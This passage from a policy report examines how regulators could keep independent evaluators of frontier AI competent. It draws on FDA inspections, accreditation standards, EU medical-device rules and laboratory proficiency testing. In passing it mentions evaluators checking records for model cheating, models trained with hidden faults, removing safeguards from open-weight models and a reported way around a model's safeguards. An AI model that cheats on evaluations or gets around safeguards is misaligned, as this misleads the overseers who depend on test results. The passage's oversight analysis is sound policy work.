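Manufacturers also had little reason to hire the organisations that were ready. They would have to pay for an inspection that the FDA did for free, and they would be inspected soon, when the FDA might not come for another five or six years. A bad result could lead to regulatory action, and one industry representative asked why a company would pay for an inspection that might end with the FDA closing it down. The main attraction was that a single visit might satisfy several countries' regulators, but some manufacturers and FDA officials doubted that it would.

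Demand remained low. In *Medical Devices*, Crosse (2008) told Congress that accredited organisations had inspected only four foreign factories under the programme in just over four years to May 2008. A separate pilot with Canada had added two. Congress had loosened the eligibility rules in 2007, but Crosse said it was too early to tell whether this would help.

These organisations probably didn't lose much skill. Foreign governments had already authorised every one of them to do similar inspections, so they could stay in practice with other clients. But they lacked practice in applying the FDA's own requirements. An AI evaluator with a narrow specialty may have no similar work to keep it in practice.

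### More licences than jobs

California's SB 813 resembles the FDA programme most closely, because developers can choose whether to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), and IVOs can register without doing compliance audits. A developer that hires one must pay for an examination that might find problems. An audit helps a developer in court, but many developers may still prefer to wait, as the device manufacturers did.

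The FRONTIER Act would create compulsory demand, which the FDA programme never had, but only from developers above the bill's high revenue and spending thresholds. If five companies qualified and each retained a different IVO, 11 of 16 licensed IVOs would have no compulsory client. The actual numbers could be quite different, and some of the 11 might work as subcontractors or carry out extra government-ordered assessments. Even so, one or two firms could easily end up with most of the biology work.

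The FDA case also shows why a count of licences can mislead. In October 2006 the agency had 16 accredited organisations, but only 7 could send out an inspector. For its yearly reports on licensed IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office would need to know how many had recently completed an evaluation in each specialty.

SB 813, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act all lack a minimum-activity rule that would expose an idle evaluator.

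### A minimum for AI evaluators

An AI authority could copy the structure of the mammography rules, but it would need a much shorter period. At METR's latest doubling rate, the time horizon of frontier models grows about 100-fold in 24 months, so an evaluation from two years ago is poor evidence that a team can test current models. A 24-month rule might also have missed the 18 months that Larkfield's biologists were idle, because they could have counted any work they did just before the designation. A 12-month rule would have revealed the gap six months before their biology contract arrived.

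The minimum should apply separately to each entry in an evaluator's scope. Larkfield's network team ran tests every month, so the firm would have met a firm-wide minimum even while its biology team was inactive. The minimum should also apply to named people who did the testing themselves, because senior staff can sign off on dozens of evaluations without running any.

No study supports a particular number. The mammography results suggest that most of the benefit comes from avoiding very low volumes, so the authority could start by requiring perhaps two complete evaluations a year for each entry, on different models, at least one recent. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. If other evaluations take about as long, a firm would need at least two to four weeks of work a year for each entry, and would also have to pay for computing. A firm that found this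 too expensive could give up the entry.

A complete evaluation would include choosing the harness, running the tests, checking the records for cheating and writing a report. If the authority counted test runs instead of complete evaluations, an evaluator could reach almost any number by running automated tests overnight.

### Substitutes for paid work

An evaluator without clients could practise on models that developers have already released, which wouldn't require a contract. Comparing its results with those published by other evaluators would give it feedback, which seemed to help the radiologists. Models deliberately trained to have a hidden fault could provide even clearer feedback.

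Public models are an incomplete substitute, though, because the evaluator wouldn't get the developer's internal test results or, in most cases, a version without safeguards. Larkfield's biologists could have practised on public models every month and still forgotten to ask a developer for such a version. Models with downloadable weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are better substitutes because the evaluator can fine-tune them, try to remove their safeguards and study their internal activity.

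The authority could require a team that has already lapsed to return under supervision. The FDA's three joint inspections are a good model, since the trainee gradually takes over. But the authority would first have to find hosts. An evaluator has little reason to retrain a rival, and a developer may not want extra people near an unreleased model. A government institute could supervise a repeat of one of its own past evaluations, or the authority could make hosting a condition of a licence. If the authority relied on volunteers, lapsed evaluators might wait years, as the FDA's trainees did.

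A firm could also send a tester on secondment for a few months to a busier evaluator, a government institute or a developer. Of the three substitutes, this probably comes closest to real work, because the tester would use current harnesses and see unreleased models. However, the tester would return to a firm whose own harness might be out of date, and a firm with only two biologists would struggle to spare one. A secondment to a developer could also create a conflict of interest if the firm later evaluated that developer's models.

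### Would a minimum protect incumbents?

Developers tend to hire evaluators they already know. If evaluators had to complete a minimum number of paid engagements to keep their designation, new firms would lose theirs for lack of clients, and then find it even harder to attract any. This could leave only the established firms, whether or not they were the best.

Mammography has a similar problem. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* recommends a minimum of 2,000 readings a year but warns that radiologists in rural areas may find this hard to reach. It also calls for supporting radiologists with low-volume practices.

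The objection is a good reason to count unpaid work too. If practice on released models counts, a new firm can meet the minimum before anyone hires it. The authority could also help with computing costs, which would be harder for a small firm to bear. And it could give new firms time to get started. The mammography rules, for example, don't apply the 960-reading minimum until two years after a physician qualifies. For AI evaluators, a year would probably be enough.

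Established firms would still have an advantage, with or without a minimum, because unreleased models are better practice than public ones and developers decide who gets to test them. Dropping the minimum would keep more firms on the register, but it wouldn't give those without clients any more practice.

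## How often should competence be re-examined, and by whom?

An evaluator can complete two evaluations a year and do both badly. Accreditors look for bad work by examining each body repeatedly, on a cycle set by ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. ISO reviewed and confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2017) in 2023, so its intervals still apply.

### One accreditation cycle

Suppose Larkfield applies for accreditation. It has to describe the scope it wants, including any limits on what it can do, and commit to meeting the requirements continually. The accreditor must then check whether it has suitable assessors for that scope, and whether they can assess Larkfield in a reasonable time.

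Next, the accreditor appoints a team of assessors and, where needed, technical experts. Larkfield learns their names in advance and can object to any of them, for instance if one works for a rival. The team reads the firm's documents first, and the accreditor can end the assessment at that point if the documents are poor enough.

The assessors then examine a sample of the firm's activities, locations and staff, taking account of risk. The accreditor must consider watching staff do the work, known as witnessing, and must justify leaving it out. At Larkfield, an assessor would sit with the network team while it set up a harness, launched the runs and searched the records for cheating.

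At the end, the assessors list in writing every requirement Larkfield fails to meet. The firm has to explain the cause of each failure and correct it by a deadline. The assessors may point out room for improvement, but they can't recommend a specific solution, which keeps them from later assessing their own advice. People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit the firm.

That decision starts a cycle of at most five years. Between full reassessments, the accreditor carries out checks called surveillance. It must assess a sample of the scope at least every two years. It must also visit the site at least every two years, unless it can justify a substitute such as a remote assessment. Before the cycle ends, it must reassess the firm against all the requirements and make a new decision.

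The standard also permits, but doesn't require, the accreditor to carry out an extraordinary assessment after a complaint or a change that may affect the firm's competence. *Surveillance phase*, a guide from Germany's national accreditor, DAkkS, likewise allows extra surveillance at any time in justified cases.

When an accreditor changes its own requirements, ISO/IEC 17011 requires it to verify that every body it has already accredited meets the new ones. Neither California's SB 813 nor New York's bill contains such a rule, but a legislature could add one by copying a single sentence from the standard.

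Many accreditors visit more often than they have to. The *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022), which the US accreditor ANAB wrote for certifiers of management systems, requires office assessments and witnessed audits at least once a year. In Europe, some national accreditors use four-year cycles and others use five-year cycles. One rule set the number of witnessed audits per cycle, so accreditors with longer cycles could witness fewer each year, a problem raised in a question to European Accreditation. An AI authority could avoid this by setting an annual minimum for witnessed audits.

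Two years between visits is far too long for frontier AI, given how fast time horizons grow. Sampling is also a problem, because an accreditor could spend its first surveillance visit on Larkfield's network team and leave the idle biologists for a later one.

### The EU is lengthening one interval and shortening another

The EU's rules for medical devices, Regulation 2017/745, require national authorities to assess each notified body at least once a year. The authorities can also visit unannounced to investigate a particular problem. The regulation originally also required a full reassessment three years after a body's designation and every fourth year after that.

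The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/502* (2023) changed both intervals to five years. There were too few notified bodies to certify all the devices that needed certificates, and the Commission wanted national authorities to concentrate on new applicants. How long competence lasts had little to do with the decision. The Commission relied on the yearly checks to catch problems between full reassessments. An authority can bring a full reassessment forward if a yearly check raises concerns or the notified body asks.

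In December 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the five-yearly reassessment. National authorities would still assess each body every year, and at least every second year a joint team would carry out the assessment. The team would normally consist of the national authority and two experts appointed by the Commission, one of whom would represent the Commission and coordinate the team. Each authority would also need an assessment programme that considers the full scope of each body's activities. This programme would replace some of what the full reassessment did.

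The proposal isn't law yet. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The UK government expects the EU to adopt the changes in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*.

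Frequent, smaller examinations by a mixed team would suit AI much better than one large examination every five years. But the EU lengthened its interval in 2023 when it ran short of people, and examiners for frontier AI are probably scarcer than examiners for medical devices. If a law requires a short interval without paying for the examiners, legislators may soon have to lengthen it.

### What the PIP scandal shows about competence

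The joint teams in the EU's rules grew out of a breast implant scandal. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold implants that a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed. In 2010 French health inspectors found that PIP had been filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design documents and its quality system, the procedures a factory uses to control its own work. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. The auditors didn't inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested.

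The case was above all a fraud, but it also exposed a gap in the duties of notified bodies. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules of the time did not generally require a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that it had to act once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

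The case's lesson about competence is less clear. A sharper auditor might have compared how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold, and noticed that the figures didn't match. But that auditor would have needed the purchase records, which the rules didn't generally require anyone to check. Reassessing TÜV Rheinland's skills more often would probably have made little difference, because its auditors could have followed the required procedure and still missed the unapproved silicone.

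An AI developer could deceive an evaluator in a similar way, by supplying a different model from the one it plans to release. Even the best harness wouldn't reveal the switch. An authority shouldn't rely on competence checks to catch it, and would need a rule requiring evaluators to confirm which model they are testing.

The scandal did show that national supervision was uneven enough to need outside help. When the European Commission (2012) proposed new rules for medical devices, it counted around 80 notified bodies, each designated and monitored by a member state. A certificate from any of them let a manufacturer sell its device throughout the EU, so a lenient authority in one country could put patients in all the others at risk. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authorities' assessments, and Regulation 2017/745 later made this permanent.

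For AI, this is a good reason to have more than one authority examine an evaluator. If several US states accredit evaluators separately, for example, developers can choose an evaluator from the least demanding state unless other states refuse to accept its approval.

### Shorter terms for bodies that cause concern

An authority that has doubts about a body can renew the body's status for a shorter time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with Boeing, whose employees carry out some aircraft certification work for the agency. In 2022, after two fatal 737 MAX crashes had drawn heavy criticism to this arrangement, Boeing asked for a five-year renewal. The FAA granted three years, to make sure the company carried out improvements. In 2025 it granted three years again.

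ANAB also allows a shorter accreditation cycle for a certifier that needs more monitoring. This gives an authority an option when it has real concerns about a body but too little evidence to suspend it. The body can keep working but will soon have to show again that it is competent.

However, a shorter term does nothing by itself until it expires. In January 2024, 19 months into Boeing's three-year term, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA added inspections and limited production without waiting for the renewal date. Boeing was checking its own products, so the case is less useful for judging how a shorter term would affect an outside evaluator.

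An AI authority would need much shorter terms than the FAA's for the difference between normal and shortened terms to matter. It might normally renew a designation for a year, but for only six months if the evaluator's last assessment was weak. California dropped the three-year term in SB 813 and currently has no set term.

### Fixed dates or triggering events?

Fixed dates matter most for dormant teams. Larkfield's biologists drew no complaints, lost no colleagues and failed no tests, so an authority that waited for such an event would never have visited. An assessor who came on a fixed date and asked them to set up a test might have found the problem within a day.

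Fixed dates work less well for Larkfield's network team. If developers switched to teams of agents a month after the annual visit, the firm could use an unsuitable method for 11 months before anyone asked about it. The authority could shorten the interval, but it would then spend much of its time examining evaluators whose situation hadn't changed.

An examination triggered by an event can come at the right time, but only if the authority learns about the event. An evaluator usually knows first that its best tester has resigned, and it may prefer to look for a replacement without telling the authority. The authority can check some of this for itself, for example by comparing the names in an evaluator's successive reports.

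Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI developers examine slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, in depth at intervals, and review major changes, including new releases and serious incidents, as they happen. Auditors would use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. They would also list the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer held.

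An authority could apply the last idea to evaluators. For example, Larkfield's entry for network attacks could be valid only until a leading model passes more than half of the firm's eight-hour tasks. Larkfield would then have a reason to request a new examination early, because its status would otherwise lapse.

The drawback is that many evaluators might lose the same entry in the same week, just when a developer needs an evaluator for a powerful new model. The authority could allow a grace period in which evaluators keep working but report only findings that their old range supports.

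### Four triggers for AI evaluators

A trigger needs a clear definition, or evaluators and officials will argue about whether it has happened. These four seem workable:

- **A new class of model.** A leading model passes more than half of the longest tasks in the evaluator's validated range, or developers start to offer a kind of system that the scope doesn't list.
- **A new type of harness.** The evaluator makes a change that it can't check by running the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, such as moving from one agent to hundreds. Routine adjustments for a new model wouldn't count.
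- **Loss of key staff.** Fewer than two people remain who have led a complete evaluation in that specialty in the past year.
- **A missed hazard.** Somebody finds a serious danger in a model after the evaluator tested for that danger and reported that it was absent.

The authority can predict roughly how often the first trigger will occur. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the number of months until a model outgrows a task set is:

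3.6 × log₂(longest task ÷ current time horizon)

When the best models had a two-hour horizon, Larkfield's longest tasks took eight hours. The horizon had to double twice to reach eight hours, which takes 7.2 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 14 months at a doubling time of 7 months. With tasks of up to 32 hours, Larkfield would have had 14.4 months at the faster rate, but it would have had to pay people to work for days on each new task.

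No one appears to have published figures for how much work such examinations would take, so the table below gives rough estimates for an evaluator with one specialty. They include only the examiners' time. The estimate for a new class of model assumes two examiners spend one week watching part of the new validation and reading the rest.

| Reason for the examination | Examiner days each time | Times a year | Examiner days a year |
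|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual visit | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| New class of model | 10 | 1.7 | 17 |
| New type of harness | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Loss of key staff | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Missed hazard | 25 | 0.2 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **39** |

Re-examination after a missed hazard takes longest because the examiners have to reconstruct an old evaluation and rerun the important parts. The evaluator may not be at fault, since the developer may have withheld a version without safeguards, or an outsider may have released a new agent framework after the test. The examiners therefore have to judge whether a competent evaluator with the same access would have found the hazard at the time.

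If an authority had 16 evaluators, as the FDA's inspection programme did, it would need 624 examiner days a year. That is about three full-time examiners, or about nine if every evaluator had three specialties. If each examiner cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, nine would cost around $3.6 million. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then money probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

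Timing might be a bigger problem, because a new class of model affects every evaluator in the specialty at once. Three examiners would need about 11 weeks to examine all 16, and the time horizon would have grown by about another 60% by then. They should start with the evaluators that have a contract to test the new model and examine those without work later.

### Who knows enough to examine an AI evaluator?

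An examiner has to recognise a poor harness and know what a good evaluator would have tried next. Many people with these skills work for developers, which gives them a conflict of interest, since they would be judging a firm that may soon judge their employer's models. A developer could still help indirectly, for instance by sharing its own detailed test results for an older model with the authority, so that the examiners could see how much an evaluator had missed.

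Government institutes are the most natural examiners. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release, so their staff stay in practice. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that CAISI could also use classified information more easily than a private firm. This could matter a great deal when it examines an evaluator of biological or cyber risks.

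Examining evaluators might cost fairly little, but CAISI is short of money. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and considers this too small to assess models systematically. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would pay for only 25 to 50 frontier audits at the lightest level. Sexton wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year. Without an increase, any time CAISI's specialists spent examining evaluators would reduce the time they had for testing models.

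An institute has conflicts of interest too. It may assume its own methods are correct and mark down an evaluator that works differently. Its staff will also find it awkward to judge a private evaluator fairly if that evaluator has found a danger the institute missed.

Political pressure is a more serious worry. Sexton describes how the US government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 after another company told officials about a way around its safeguards. Those officials hadn't taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, and no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models. An evaluator might reasonably fear losing its licence if it published an unwelcome finding about a developer the government favoured.

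Peer assessors, drawn from other evaluators, probably have the most current knowledge of harnesses and elicitation. But the field is so small that they would often be examining a direct competitor. They might be too harsh in order to win the competitor's clients, or too lenient because the competitor would examine them next year. They would also see its unpublished tasks, which are among its most valuable property. If only five firms could supply good assessors, the authority might have one or two left after excluding the firm under examination, the firm that last assessed it and any rival for a current contract.

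The third option is a panel of outside experts, like those the FRONTIER Act would create to advise on licences. A panel could include virologists, statisticians and security researchers who have never worked for an evaluator. They could judge whether a biology test measures anything useful, but most wouldn't know whether the test harness had limited the model's performance. Some may receive research funding from a developer or own shares in one. Because they have other jobs, they may not be able to spare a week at short notice when a new model appears.

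A mixed team, like the EU's joint assessments, seems better than any of these alone. A government institute could lead it, with one assessor from another evaluator and one expert on the risk in question. The members' conflicts of interest would differ, so one member's bias would be less likely to decide the result. An official outside the team should make the final decision, as ISO/IEC 17011 requires of accreditors.

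The team would also need a quick way to settle disagreements. Under the EU's 2025 proposal, any member of a joint team could refer a dispute to a group representing the national authorities, which would have up to 60 days to give its view. The whole evaluation of a frontier model could take less time than that.

### Who examines the examiners?

ISO/IEC 17011 also covers the accreditor's own staff. Before an accreditor opens a new field, it has to consider whether it has the competence and resources, and how it will get the expertise it lacks. It must train its assessors, formally authorise them and monitor their work. Each assessor must normally be observed during an assessment at least every three years.

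An accreditor can bring in outside experts for technical questions, but it can't outsource the decision to accredit. The people who make that decision must be able to evaluate the assessors' findings. An accreditor with no AI specialists of its own would therefore struggle when two outside experts disagreed about an evaluation harness. It would also need to observe its AI assessors much more often than every three years, since their knowledge goes out of date too.

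Accreditors evaluate one another with support from six regional groups, according to IAF (2026). *Peer Evaluators*, from IAAC, the regional group for the Americas, explains that evaluators read an accreditor's documents, watch its assessors on site and analyse how it reaches decisions.

This works well in a mature field such as electrical testing, where the visiting evaluators can draw on many people who understand the measurements. In frontier AI, the visitors might know no more about harnesses than the accreditor they are checking. They could confirm that it had trained its assessors, kept good records and separated assessment from decisions, but still not know whether the evaluator it accredited was competent.

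Adding another level of examiners wouldn't solve this, because they would come from the same small group of experts. Giving evaluators a problem whose answer the examiner already knows would help more. An examiner who has a model with a known fault can see whether Larkfield finds the fault, even if the examiner couldn't have found it alone.

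## Does proficiency testing catch weak laboratories?

For decades, laboratories have checked their work by testing shared samples. In 1946, volunteer laboratories in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware tested the same 12 blood samples. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) reports that most results were unsatisfactory and that the laboratories differed substantially from one another.

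Later evidence suggests that proficiency tests catch very poor laboratories fairly reliably but often miss mediocre ones. A laboratory may also do better when it knows it is being tested than it does on an ordinary day.

### How a round works

ISO 13528 provides statistical methods for use with ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for proficiency testing providers. A provider might, for example, want to know how well laboratories measure lead in drinking water.

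1. The provider prepares a large batch of water with a realistic amount of lead in it and divides the batch into bottles.
2. It checks that the bottles are alike, which is called homogeneity. Typically it picks ten or more at random and measures each one twice. The differences between bottles should be small compared with the error it is willing to accept from a laboratory.
3. It checks stability, meaning that the amount of lead won't change in the post or on a shelf.
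4. It sets the assigned value, the value it will treat as correct, and keeps this secret until the deadline for results.
5. Each laboratory measures its bottle with its usual method and reports a result.
6. The provider scores the results, sends every laboratory a report and offers advice to those that did badly.

A laboratory can't correct its answer after submitting it, even if somebody only copied a number wrongly. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006) explain in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* that this is because the test covers every step of producing a result, including the calculation and the report. They expect providers to run between 2 and 10 rounds a year. Providers such as Chemical Proficiency Testing, which belongs to the Australian government, base their procedures on this protocol and on ISO 13528 (*CPT Statistical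 Manual*, 2019).

If one bottle contained more lead than the rest, the laboratory that received it could fail through no fault of its own. Even uniform test items can be a poor imitation of real work. *Performance in Proficiency Testing* (Rej, 1995) describes an experiment in which New York State sent laboratories three versions of a blood sample. The standard deviation of their HDL cholesterol results was 11.4% of the average for ordinary liquid serum and 52.1% for freeze-dried material. The freeze-dried results alone would have made the laboratories look much worse at testing patients than they were.

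### The z-score

The provider usually turns each result, x, into a z-score:

z = (x − assigned value) / standard deviation for proficiency assessment

If the assigned value is 50 micrograms of lead per litre and the standard deviation for proficiency assessment is 5, a laboratory that reports 58 gets a z-score of 1.6, and one that reports 66 gets 3.2.

Thompson and colleagues recommend basing the standard deviation for proficiency assessment on how accurate a result has to be for its purpose, rather than on how widely the laboratories' results vary. An uncertainty of 10% is probably good enough for many environmental measurements, but a dealer pricing a shipment of scrap that contains gold needs a much smaller one. A provider that follows this advice can find that most of the participating laboratories aren't accurate enough. If it used the spread of the results instead, the standard would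 loosen whenever the laboratories got worse.

Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network of analytical chemists, gives the usual limits. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable. If a laboratory has no systematic error and its results vary by exactly the permitted standard deviation, about 1 in 20 of its scores will fall outside ±2, and about 3 in 1,000 outside ±3.

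These limits protect good laboratories from false alarms, but they also let some weak ones through. If a laboratory's equipment always reads 10 micrograms too high, its average z-score is 2. With the same random variation, it gets an unacceptable score in only about 16% of rounds and has a 42% chance of avoiding one for five rounds. Nearly all of its five scores would still be high, which would look suspicious. An accreditor should therefore look at the whole series of scores as well as the failures.

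### Where does the right answer come from?

A provider can determine the assigned value independently of the participants' results, for instance by adding a known amount of lead to pure water or by paying a reference laboratory to measure the sample with an especially accurate method. Or it can use the participants' consensus, such as their average after removing extreme results.

Consensus is cheap and works when most participants are right. But if the water really contains 50 micrograms per litre and most laboratories use an instrument that reads 20% high, the consensus will be close to 60. A laboratory that correctly reports 50 will then get a z-score of about −2 and a warning from the provider.

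Peterson and colleagues note that US programmes mostly compare a laboratory's results with those of other laboratories, often a "peer group" that uses the same kind of instrument, rather than with a true value. This avoids penalising a laboratory for its choice of instrument, but it can hide an error that the whole group shares. They cite tests for LDL cholesterol and for haemoglobin A1c, which doctors use to monitor diabetes, where several methods give biased results. AI evaluators that all used weak harnesses could likewise agree with one another and all be wrong.

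Consensus grading also fails on difficult samples. Under the US rules in the eCFR, a provider generally grades a sample only if at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or at least 80% of all participants, agree on the answer. The samples that would best separate an excellent laboratory from an ordinary one may therefore go ungraded.

### The US rules for clinical laboratories

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) made proficiency testing compulsory for most US laboratories that test patient samples, but not for those that run only simple tests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers the rules. According to CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), about 36,000 laboratories had to enrol as of January 2020.

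For most substances, the provider sends at least five samples in each of three events a year. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests* requires a laboratory to score 80% to pass an event, which means getting four of five samples right. If it fails two events in a row, or two out of three, its performance is "unsuccessful" and it can face sanctions. Some tests have a higher pass mark. A laboratory that identifies blood groups must get every sample right, because a transfusion of the wrong type could kill a patient.

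A laboratory that fails a single event must find the problem, train its staff and record what it did. If it doesn't take part, it normally scores zero. The regulator may excuse a laboratory that had suspended patient testing at the time, but only if the laboratory told the authorities promptly and took part in the previous two events. This rule would be useful for dormant AI evaluators. Under it, Larkfield's biologists would have had to take several tests during their 18 months without clients.

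CMS has also had trouble keeping the tests up to date. The list of compulsory substances dated from 1992, before haemoglobin A1c was a routine test. Instruments had also become more accurate, so the old limits for acceptable results were too loose. CMS proposed a revision in February 2019 and published the final rule in July 2022. The State Hygienic Laboratory's *CMS-3355-F Final Rule* (2024) gives 1 January 2025 as the implementation date.

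The revision added 29 substances, including haemoglobin A1c, removed 5, and tightened many of the limits. A glucose result used to be acceptable within 10% of the target value, and now must be within 8% or 6 milligrams per decilitre, whichever is greater. A haemoglobin A1c result must be within 8%, and a potassium result within 0.3 millimoles per litre.

The process took so long partly because the substances and limits are written into a regulation. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024), a memo to state inspectors, points out that changing them requires formal rulemaking. An AI authority should put only the duty to take tests into its regulations and let a technical body choose what the tests cover. Otherwise, evaluators could spend years passing tests based on models no longer in use.

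### How often would the rule catch a weak laboratory?

Suppose a laboratory gets 80% of samples right, and its result on one sample tells us nothing about its result on the next. Its chance of getting at least four out of five right is:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.737

It therefore fails an event about 26% of the time. Its chance of failing at least two events out of three is:

3 × 0.263² × 0.737 + 0.263³ = 0.171

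The table gives the same calculation for other laboratories, and extends it to two years.

| Samples the laboratory gets right | Fails one event | Unsuccessful within 1 year | Unsuccessful within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| 80% | 26% | 17% | 37% |
| 70% | 47% | 46% | 76% |
| 50% | 81% | 91% | 99% |

Proficiency testing will almost certainly catch a laboratory that gets half its samples wrong within a year. But a laboratory that gets a fifth of them wrong has an 83% chance of not being caught in one year, and a 63% chance of not being caught in two.

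Increasing each event to ten samples, with the pass mark still at 80%, would raise the chance of catching the 80% laboratory in a year only from 17% to 24%. Because the laboratory's accuracy equals the pass mark, it would pass about half of its events even with thousands of samples. To catch it reliably, the regulator would have to raise the pass mark, and then add samples so that good laboratories didn't fail by chance.

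Clinical laboratories also take many of these tests at once. A laboratory that is right on 80% of samples for each of 20 unrelated substances has about a 98% chance of being unsuccessful on at least one of them within a year. An AI evaluator with only one or two specialties would have far fewer chances to fail.

Errors aren't independent, because a badly calibrated machine can spoil all five samples in an event. If a laboratory that gets 80% of samples right made all its errors by getting every sample wrong in one event out of five, its chance of being unsuccessful within a year would fall to about 10%. But a laboratory whose machine was always badly calibrated would fail every event.

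The rule is much better at avoiding false accusations. When CMS revised the limits, it aimed for about 1% to 2% of laboratories to miss each sample. If every laboratory missed 2% of samples at random, only about 1 in 23,000 would be unsuccessful on a given substance within a year. CMS acknowledges that failures aren't spread randomly across laboratories. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories*, which analysed tests for inherited disorders of metabolism from 2004 to 2014, found that a minority of laboratories made most of the errors. A laboratory that the rule flags therefore probably has a real problem, but the rule may also pass laboratories that have problems.

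Frontier models also change quickly relative to the time proficiency testing takes. A year of tests catches only about half of the laboratories that are right 70% of the time. At METR's latest doubling rate, the time horizon of frontier models grows about tenfold in a year, so an evaluator's first result of the year would be weak evidence of its ability to test the models released at the end.

### Testing individuals

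Under CLIA, proficiency testing usually assesses the laboratory, but for Pap smears, which people examine under a microscope for signs of cervical cancer, each examiner must take a test at least once a year. They have two hours to examine ten slides and need 90% to pass.

The correct answers are unusually well founded, because at least three pathologists must agree unanimously on each slide and a tissue biopsy must confirm every slide that shows a cancer or a precancerous change. The scoring also reflects the harm each mistake could do. A correct answer earns 10 points, calling a low-grade change normal earns 0, and calling a serious change normal loses 5. Someone who makes that last mistake once and gets the other nine slides right scores 85 and fails. *The potential for failure in gynecologic regulatory proficiency testing* (2006) calls this mistake an automatic failure.

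Those who fail take another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, they must get extra training, and someone else must re-examine all their slides until they pass a 20-slide test. If they fail that too, they must stop examining slides until they complete at least 35 hours of education and pass a new test.

Even this strict test can miss a dangerous weakness. A set may contain as few as one slide with a serious abnormality. Suppose a set has two, and the person taking the test misses one such slide in five but makes no other mistakes. That person has a 64% chance of passing at the first attempt, and only a 13% chance of failing both the first test and the retest. An AI authority that cares mainly about missed dangers would need to include several dangerous cases in each test.

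An AI authority would benefit from testing individuals, because an evaluation firm could otherwise give every test to its best employee. But results also depend on the firm's harness and computing budget, so the authority would still need to test the whole team.

### Have failure rates fallen?

In many programmes, laboratories have improved since testing began. New York State introduced proficiency testing for two hormones, lutropin and follitropin, and repeated it four months later. Rej reports that the average score for lutropin rose from 80.1% to 91.4%, and the number of laboratories failing fell from 19 to 6. For follitropin, failures fell from 10 to 1. Part of the gain came from laboratories that stopped offering the hormone tests. That may still have been good for patients, if the laboratories that stopped were the weak ones.

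*Global Performance of Human Papillomavirus Typing, Screening, and Evaluation* covers a longer period, from 2008 to 2024, in which the share of fully correct results rose from 26.0% to 81.1%. The share of results produced with commercial test kits also rose, from 60.0% to 88.8%, so better kits may explain some of the improvement. But the share of fully correct results fell from 68.1% in 2017 to below 50% in 2019 before recovering.

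Europe's official laboratories for genetically modified food also seem to have become more consistent. *Ten years of proficiency testing reveals an improvement in the analytical performance* compared 62 of them and found that most of the extreme results came from the early rounds, between 2010 and 2014. But Brazil's public laboratories that count CD4 cells, a measure of how far HIV has damaged the immune system, showed no such trend. According to *External quality assessment for CD4 + T-lymphocyte count test*, between 7% and 15% of them failed in each of ten rounds from 2011 to 2015.

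None of these programmes had a control group, so better equipment or practice at taking tests could explain the gains. CMS cites a more useful comparison by Howerton and colleagues, which found that scores for almost every substance examined improved after CLIA, and improved more in laboratories that hadn't previously had to take proficiency tests. Those laboratories also had more room to improve, and CLIA introduced other requirements at the same time, but we would expect this pattern if testing helped.

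Following up on failures probably matters more than the score. Westgard, a company that trains laboratory staff, describes a College of American Pathologists study of repeated failures. Half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem, such as a faulty instrument or method. The laboratories blamed the test's format or materials for only 4.4% of the failures.

As laboratories improve, a regulator learns less from testing them. In one New York State blood-cell test that Rej describes, 78% of about 600 laboratories got a perfect score and only two failed. The regulator could still use the test to identify the two worst laboratories, but not to rank the hundreds with perfect scores. METR had the same problem when AI models began to pass nearly all of its tasks.

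### Do scores predict routine accuracy?

New York State's inspectors found a good way to check whether proficiency test scores reflect a laboratory's ordinary work. At annual inspections, they collected leftover patient samples that the laboratory had already analysed and sent them to the state's own laboratory, which measured them again with a reference method. The original analysts couldn't have given these samples special treatment, because they had reported the results before anyone asked for the samples.

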